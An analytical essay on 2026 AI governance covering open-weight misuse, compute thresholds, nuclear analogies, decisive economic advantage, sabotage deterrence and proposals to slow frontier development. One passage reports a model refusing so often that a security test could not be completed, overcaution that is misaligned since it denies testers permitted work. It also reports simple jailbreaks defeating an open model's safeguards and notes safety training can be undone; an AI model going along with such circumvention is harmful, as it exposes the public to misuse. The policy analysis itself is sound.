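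For misuse, the preparation period depends on the fastest developer willing to publish its weights, so the controls have to slow that developer. If one company caught up in five months and published its weights, it would make no difference that a hundred others were years behind. In 2026 the fastest developers willing to publish were mostly Chinese, so controls on China are relevant to misuse, but an American company that published a frontier model would end the period at once.

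Stealing a frontier model's weights could end the delay before others catch up, at least for the thief. Protecting the weights is therefore one of the few measures that help against every kind of attacker, and it requires no surveillance of the public. But it doesn't stop others from working out how to build the same thing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a study by Toby Ord, who concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos would let the key ideas leak and rivals stay close behind.

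### Why fixed compute thresholds weaken

Legislators favor regulating by training compute because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also uses training compute as a proxy for risk.

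By Epoch AI's estimates, the European threshold falls between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which had similar abilities. It covers o1, whose weights OpenAI kept private, but not R1, which anyone can download. The European Commission can also designate smaller models as risky, but that requires judging each model separately, which the threshold was supposed to avoid.

Lowering the threshold means inspecting many more computing centres. A chip of the kind that trained many models in 2024 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A centre with 5,000 of them would need 19 months for a run of 10^26 operations, two months for 10^25 and six days for 10^24. An inspector could nearly ignore such a centre if the threshold were 10^26, but would have to check its activity every week if it were 10^24. Scher and Thiergart add that several centres of about this size could train one model together,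 so a treaty might have to cover even quite small ones.

A lower threshold also catches more harmless models. Many older or less efficient models took a lot of compute to train but can't do anything dangerous. A follower can also stay under the threshold by distilling someone else's model or by having its own model use more compute when it answers.

Compute thresholds work better for identifying the few developers likely to reach a new capability first. They have become less reliable even for this purpose if, as Kaplan says, some Claude models advanced the frontier in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. A government could instead base its thresholds on what models can do in tests. But it can test a model only after someone has trained it, and by then a thief or the developer may already have distributed the weights.

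### Decisions to publish

A developer who finds a serious problem in a closed model can change the safeguards, ban a user or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer who publishes the weights loses these options permanently, since copies can spread to machines that nobody monitors. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but someone with the weights can often undo that training easily.

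Anthropic's researchers found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, but SaferAI found a similar contrast between GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, which refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its security test. Far.ai also found hundreds of ways round the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because these models are closed, xAI and Google can repair the weaknesses.

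A published model can also become more dangerous later. Toner mentions that a new technique might suddenly make already widespread models much better at hacking. Tests before release measure only what testers could get a model to do with the methods available at the time. Developers can't undo publication, but they can delay it, which is a reason to wait whenever the risk is uncertain.

Chinese developers have tried some intermediate steps. Z.AI's two weeks of restricted access gave its security partners a short head start, about a tenth of the five months since Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic went further by requiring organizations to register before using their most capable security models. Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's attack skills, which could allow more time to prepare for those skills without holding back the rest of the model. However, someone with the weights could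 try to train the skills back in, and it is unclear how expensive that would be.

There are good reasons to publish model weights. AISI, which does some of its own safety research on open weights, notes that users can keep their data private, adapt the model and rely on it not changing. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* defends open models and describes earlier alarms about them, especially about biology in the GPT-4 era, as largely hypothetical. But it treats an open model at the level of Mythos Preview as a harder case because the world's software is already vulnerable. That seems right, and it suggests judging each capability separately rather than being for or against open weights in general.

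Regulation has not kept up with open-weight models. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) finds significant gaps in how the EU's AI Act and its code of practice deal with them. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for security risks but reportedly leaves out open ones. Reviewing closed models is still useful because it helps defenders prepare for new capabilities. But by the threshold argument, misuse is more likely to come from open models.

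### The comparison with nuclear nonproliferation

Nuclear nonproliferation is the obvious precedent for restricting AI, and Toner explains the weakness of the comparison with a thought experiment. In it, a bomb needs less uranium each year, and the uranium needs less enrichment. Inspectors could start by watching a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to investigate anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology has not developed that way, and the material for a bomb is still hard to make.

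AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no input that can be controlled as fissile material can. Chips come closest because a handful of companies in a few countries dominate their production, but smugglers have evaded controls on them and competitors can eventually learn to make them. The article also says that a state gains a great deal from even the crudest nuclear weapon, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. That is a good reason to doubt that AI as a whole has a single threshold, but it is less persuasive for a particular misuse, which may well require a minimum level of capability.

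Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, see chips as more of a physical bottleneck but point to other differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Making bomb fuel involves steps that a peaceful power programme doesn't need, whereas the same AI model can help design a medicine or a poison. Private companies also dominate AI development. In 2023 they built 51 notable machine-learning models, while governments built two. Klyman and Piliero therefore favour restraining behaviour, as Presidents Obama and Xi did in 2015 when they pledged not to steal intellectual property by hacking. Such pledges can influence states but do little to stop criminals or terrorists, who are the main worry in arguments about misuse.

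Nuclear controls were also burdensome, which people who recommend copying them sometimes forget. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* lists decades of diplomacy, continuous spending and even military confrontation, and adds that the controls were enforceable only because enriched uranium was scarce. Similar controls on AI might be as burdensome and less effective.

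Hatz offers the best defence of the comparison, based on a review of 43 works that use it. She argues that it can be informative even where it does not hold, because we can learn from finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. One study she reviews attributes the success of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a shared interest between the superpowers, which were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China might have a similar interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, and Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese experts on whether the two countries could cooperate. To do so, they would soon have to discuss what Chinese companies may publish. That would be difficult, since Xi has endorsed open weights and, according to a Stanford researcher quoted by The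 Next Web, China's AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

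## Which of the two matters for strategic stability

The United States and China may both want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, but each also has to worry about the other. Nuclear strategists distinguish two kinds of stability between rivals. Crisis stability is high if neither side expects to do better by attacking first when war seems close. Arms-race stability is high if neither side expects to gain much by building more or better weapons, or to lose much by holding back.

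Suppose a government thinks its rival will attack with probability p. It expects to lose A if it strikes first and B if the rival does. Striking first looks better when

p > A / B.

If striking first would hardly reduce the damage, the government has to be almost certain that an attack is coming before a first strike makes sense. But if striking first would cut the damage to a fifth, it makes sense once the government puts the chance of an attack at just over 20%. The rival can make the same calculation, so each side's fear gives the other more reason to attack.

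An advance at the frontier is dangerous if it makes a first strike more effective, or if a follower expects it soon will. But a follower that can already retaliate with terrible damage may not care much how far ahead the leader is. American officials argued about this in 1949, when the Soviet Union had just caught up on the fission bomb.

### The hydrogen bomb dispute of 1949

American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, some senior officials did not want to believe the result and needed more evidence. The Atomic Energy Commission then asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, whether the United States should respond with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos,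 chaired the committee.

All eight members who met that October advised against it, although they thought the bomb had a better than even chance of working within five years. Their main reason was moral, since a bomb with no upper limit on its power would mostly kill civilians. They also argued on strategic grounds that if the Soviet Union ever used a hydrogen bomb, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of fission bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi added that Washington should invite other countries to pledge not to build the weapon. They thought other countries would probably detect a test that broke the pledge, and that the existing stock would be enough to respond.

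Their opponents included the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission, and Senator Brien McMahon. They expected Stalin to build the bomb whatever the United States did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said it would be intolerable for only the Soviet Union to have the weapon, partly because this would demoralise the American public. In January 1950 President Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the bomb. They said yes, and he ordered the work to go ahead.

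The opponents of restraint were right about Soviet intentions. Andrei Sakharov, who had worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb since 1948, later wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Even so, restraint would not necessarily have been dangerous. Herbert York, the first director of Livermore, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited for a Soviet thermonuclear test and still been fairly safe. In November 1952 the United States tested a 500-kiloton fission bomb, which was powerful enough to destroy most cities. The American thermonuclear lead lasted between nine months and three years, depending on which Soviet test one counts, and it is hard to identify anything the United States gained from it.

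Later history mostly supports the committee on how much is enough. China kept no more than a few hundred warheads for half a century, while the United States and the Soviet Union at one time had tens of thousands each. But a small force deters an attack only if some of it would survive one, which is why countries put missiles on submarines. A lead in explosive power mattered little once the other side could retaliate, though a lead in finding and destroying its weapons would have mattered a great deal.

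AI might provide a lead of that kind. The Modern War Institute essay considers whether very advanced systems could locate submarines from their wakes or tiny changes in water temperature. It also describes how AI could help hide submarines, for instance by running swarms of underwater decoys. A decisive advantage in this contest might be brief and hard for either side to recognise at the time. That uncertainty could encourage arms racing and aggressive spying, though it could also make a first strike look too risky.

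### How a lead could become decisive

A country might also turn a lead in AI into a much larger economy. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND Corporation report, studies when an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any job a person can) would keep growing until a rival could no longer compete. It compares two blocs of countries on the quality of their AI, how widely their economies use it, and how much hardware they have to run it.

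An advantage in one dimension can add to the others. Better AI is worth using more widely, wide use gives developers experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more chips. On the other side, ideas spread to the follower and the leader runs out of new places to use the technology. Call the gap in quality x and the gap in use z. While chips are plentiful and the initial head start has worn off, Sytsma's equations amount to

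change in x = −d·x + β·z

change in z = ρ·x − s·z.

Here d is the rate at which a gap in quality closes by itself, and s is the rate at which a gap in use closes by itself. β measures how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ measures how much better technology widens its use. If d and s are positive, the gaps grow when βρ is larger than ds and shrink when it is smaller. If d and s are both 0.2, each gap would halve in about three and a half years by itself, but both gaps grow if β and ρ are both above 0.2.

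Scarce chips usually help the follower, because the leader can't use its better AI as widely as it would like. The danger is then that the leader uses its income to buy more chips. If μ measures how strongly income increases chip purchases and h is the rate at which a hardware gap closes, the gaps grow when βμ > d(h − μ), assuming investment adjusts quickly. With d and h at 0.15 and μ at 0.05, β has to exceed 0.3. If chips were plentiful, with the same d, s at 0.15 and ρ at 0.4, β would only have to exceed about 0.06.

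The gaps could also grow faster if AI does AI research, because a lead in quality may then produce a larger one. That would make d negative, and the gaps would grow whatever the other numbers are.

Nobody knows the real numbers, so Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The gaps closed in only about a fifth of them. In many of the others, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96% of those extreme cases had a negative d. But Sytsma drew d evenly between −0.50 and 0.30, so five-eighths of all runs started with a negative d. The simulations therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a decisive advantage is, but they are better evidence about what it would depend on.

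The length of the head start made little difference to whether the gaps closed. When investment adjusted quickly, they closed in 20% of runs with a three-month head start and 22% with a 24-month one. The longer head start mainly made the extreme outcome more common, raising it from 46% of runs to 62%. In this model, even a three-month lead can become permanent if the feedback is strong enough, and weak feedback can allow a two-year lead to disappear.

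Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that it works reliably. The equations also hold d constant however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, as Aghion and Howitt assume countries do, the gap would settle at some very large size instead of growing forever. A gap that large might still be decisive.

### Automated research and short leads

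Whether d is already negative is disputed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next ones. This is called recursive self-improvement, and in its full form AI would design and train its own successors without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's engineers deliver eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Scientific American quotes academics who doubt that anything so dramatic is happening, including Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who thinks the big companies are jumping on a "hype train".

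Even if research does speed itself up, a follower could go through the same acceleration a few months later, so its lag in months would stay the same while the gap in capability grew. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the paper's main scenario, this takes 18 months at full speed, and half of the progress comes in the last three months. By its equations, when the leader finishes, an equally fast follower would have covered 49% of the distance if it were three months behind, 35% if it were five, and 25% if it were seven.

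The follower would still reach the same capabilities three, five or seven months after the leader. For the lead to become permanent, the leader would have to use those months to stop the follower, for example by disabling its computers, or to keep it from getting the chips it needs, or the follower would have to have depended on copying models that the leader now keeps private. So a lead of a few months is dangerous mainly because of what the leader might do in that time, or what the follower thinks the leader might do.

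### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whose nonproliferation proposals Toner opposes, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a follower has a reason to stop a rival from building an AI far more capable than people. The follower would be at the rival's mercy if the rival controlled the AI, and everyone might suffer if the rival lost control of it. The follower doesn't need an equally good model to stop the project. It could steal information, interfere with training through covert cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb data centres.

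*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each state refrains from an all-out bid for dominance because it expects that the others would sabotage the attempt. The paper argues that the leading AI powers are already in this situation, and it suggests ways to make it safer. States could tell each other what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities, and allow some inspection of each other's projects.

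The comparison with mutual assured destruction is weak in an important respect, because MAIM requires a state to attack a project before it has harmed anyone, and perhaps more than once. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so if deterrence works it never has to act. Sytsma's simulations suggest why a state that believed their results would want to act early, without waiting for proof. When a follower began to resist only after the leader's income was five times its own, a broad programme of denial prevented the extreme outcome in 68% of cases without self-improving AI, but in 6% of cases with it.

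It would also have trouble getting proof. The Modern War Institute essay points out that states are unlikely to know when a rival has crossed the threshold to superintelligence, or when AI has begun to improve itself. An AI project produces nothing like the radioactive dust that revealed the Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Leading companies use models internally for weeks or months before outsiders learn about them, and if Kaplan is right that a developer can stay at the frontier without enormous training runs, satellites won't reveal much either. A state might therefore overlook the project it feared or attack an ordinary one.

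Sabotage would probably also cause only a delay. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not end it. Copies of a model's weights, and the knowledge of how to train it, would survive the loss of a data centre. If a leader is five months ahead and sabotage sets it back six months, the follower is then a month ahead, and the old leader has the same reason to sabotage the new one. If each can reliably do this, perhaps neither will bid for dominance, as Hendrycks and his colleagues hope. But each act of sabotage between two nuclear powers could also start a war.

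Supporters can reply that deterrence has never needed certainty. Large AI projects employ thousands of people who may talk, and use power stations that are easy to find. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, but this is only mildly reassuring, since Iran had no nuclear weapons and took some time to find out why its centrifuges were failing.

### Reasons to think a lead matters less

In 2026, the best open-weight models trail the frontier by three to seven months on most measures. On tasks where performance has a ceiling, a follower can catch up and stay level. A state that gets every capability within half a year has little reason to risk a war over the gap, unless it believes a six-month lead could be decisive.

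The political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions whether being first matters so much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain power from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, mainly by spreading it through the whole economy. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to America's ability to train ordinary engineers who could use machine tools in many industries. In the 1980s, Japan excelled in memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States had more people who could use computers in other industries. Because such changes took decades, followers had time to adopt what others had invented, and some did so better than the inventors.

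Ding's evidence suggests that having better technology doesn't quickly lead an economy to use it more, which is a reason to expect a low ρ in Sytsma's equations. With d and s at 0.15, lowering ρ from 0.4 to 0.05 raises the β needed for a growing gap from about 0.06 to 0.45. But in the same equations, slow adoption can also work against a follower. If the leader's economy adopts faster, good open-weight models won't close the gap in use.

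Ding's argument is most persuasive about economic growth and less so about weapons, since a single government agency could use a new way of breaking into an enemy's command system without waiting for the rest of the economy. The hydrogen bomb, similarly, did not have to spread through American industry. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts that such a weapon would be enough by itself and asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter. Nobody has given a detailed answer, and the people most worried about such domination may reply that working out a detailed plan would require a superintelligence.

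Racing could also become less attractive if catching up is easy. In Gan's model, companies race partly because the first to finish wins a larger commercial prize, while all of them share the risk of a catastrophe. If every company published its discoveries at once, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. Quick diffusion might therefore reduce racing while making misuse more likely.

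States may be less rational about this than Gan's companies. China hurried its hydrogen bomb test in 1967 to beat France, although testing after France would have made no military difference.

### The proposals to pace the frontier

In 2026, people inside the leading companies began to ask for limits on how fast those companies develop AI. Anthropic said in June that it would support a pause on the condition that several well-resourced developers in more than one country stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government in July to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

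Amodei's essay followed in September. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believes an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Under his three-step plan, independent evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

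On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it has no penalties and does not limit speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

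The speed limit would be a wait before a company could use a new frontier model to help build the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) gives the proposed legal wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and is delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the 14-day wait could get longer.

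Gan's model suggests why Amodei wants a law. In it, three companies racing each other finish the dangerous period in 18 months. A common rule that maximised their joint interests would extend that to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The 75% is an assumption Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he chose the model's settings so that the companies would race as fast as that group expects. The comparison between policies is more informative than the percentages. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less of the benefit than it would under a common rule.

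### What a 90-day halt does to a lead

The effect of a complete halt in the leader's progress is easier to calculate than that of a waiting period, and it gives an upper limit on how much of its lead the leader could lose by waiting. In this calculation, 90 days counts as three months, and the lead is the number of months of normal progress between the leader and the follower. Followers are assumed to normally advance at the same speed as the leader and to keep advancing when it stops.

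| Lead before the halt | When the halt ends | Later, if followers do not depend on the leader | Later, if half their progress depends on it | Later, if all of it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 0 | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| 5 months | 2 months | 2 months | 3.5 months | 5 months |
| 7 months | 4 months | 4 months | 5.5 months | 7 months |

A follower that depends on the leader still gains three months at first, because it has not yet copied everything the leader did before stopping. If the follower is five months behind and can only copy, it reaches the leader's stopping point five months after the halt began, which is two months after the leader started again. It then has nothing new to copy for three months, because the leader did nothing new during the halt, and the leader pulls away. Eight months after the halt began, the lead is five months again. Leads of three and seven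 months are restored after six and ten months.

The middle case probably describes the best Chinese developers most accurately. They distil from American models and follow American ideas, but they also do a lot of their own research, and nobody has measured the proportion.

Companies would have to wait again after every major new model, so the losses would add up. If followers don't depend on the leader at all, a three-month lead disappears after one complete halt, a five-month lead during the second, and a seven-month lead during the third. If half of their progress depends on the leader, the same leads take two, four and five halts to disappear.

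Amodei's wait would delay a company much less than a halt would, because the company could continue its research with the previous model. If the new model would have made research 1.5 times as fast, going without it for 90 days sets the company back about one month. If it would have doubled the speed, the delay is a month and a half. At the 1.5-times speedup, Anthropic's 14-day wait set it back less than five days.

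A halt might also delay the leader by less than the length of the halt, since the leader's new chips keep arriving. In Gan's scenario, a three-month halt at the beginning of the 18 months would delay the finish by only about 1.1 months. A halt from the fifteenth month to the eighteenth would delay it by about 2.6 months. But Gan puts three-quarters of the danger in the last three months, when slowing down would delay the finish the most.

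### What the critics say

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that the plan would help China. He would have a good case if American companies halted for 90 days after every new model while Chinese companies carried on. His case is weaker against the actual proposal, because losing about a month per model would use up a five-month lead slowly, and only if Chinese progress did not depend on American models.

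Others think the wait is far too short. Häggström had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says he first took Amodei to be offering to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 is more accurate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Leavy and Häggström can't both be right about the same policy, since a wait that hardly slows the leader gives little help to China and little time for safety research.

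Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees more fundamentally. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so the United States probably can't slow down alone for long enough. Lifland wants the country to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

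The arithmetic supports Lifland on one point. A lead of three to seven months allows a few months of caution, and no plausible amount of dependence on the leader would extend that to years. Amodei could still be right if a year or two is enough to solve the main safety problems, but even that is longer than the present lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that all will go well if everyone does their job.

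Some critics object to who is proposing the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and thinks the industry should not regulate itself. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public only days before its June warning. A leader does gain if everyone has to slow down together, because its lead lasts longer. That is a reason to have governments set the rules, which Amodei also wants, but it doesn't affect whether the danger is real. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's November proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic.

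An agreement with China would also need verification. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, but that most other methods needed years of research. One promising idea is to limit how much data can flow between groups of chips, so that they could answer users' questions but not train a large model together. This would do little to enforce Amodei's wait, because a company could use the permitted groups of chips to have a new model do research. Inspectors would have to know what the model was working on, which would require something like the access that Amodei proposes for evaluators. China and the United States would both have to let foreigners into their most valuable laboratories. IFP recommends that the two governments use their existing talks on AI to start preparing ways to verify an agreement.

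Anthropic would like a longer lead. In an essay about AI leadership in 2028, it argues that the United States and its allies could lock in an advantage of 12 to 24 months if they stopped Chinese companies from evading export controls and distilling American models. That lead could allow the year or two of caution that Amodei wants. It would also frighten China much more than a five-month lead, and if Hendrycks and his colleagues are right, it would give China more reason for sabotage. The United States could reduce that fear by slowing down visibly and letting Chinese inspectors check, but a promise to be careful would probably not be enough, just as Stalin would not have believed such a promise in 1949.
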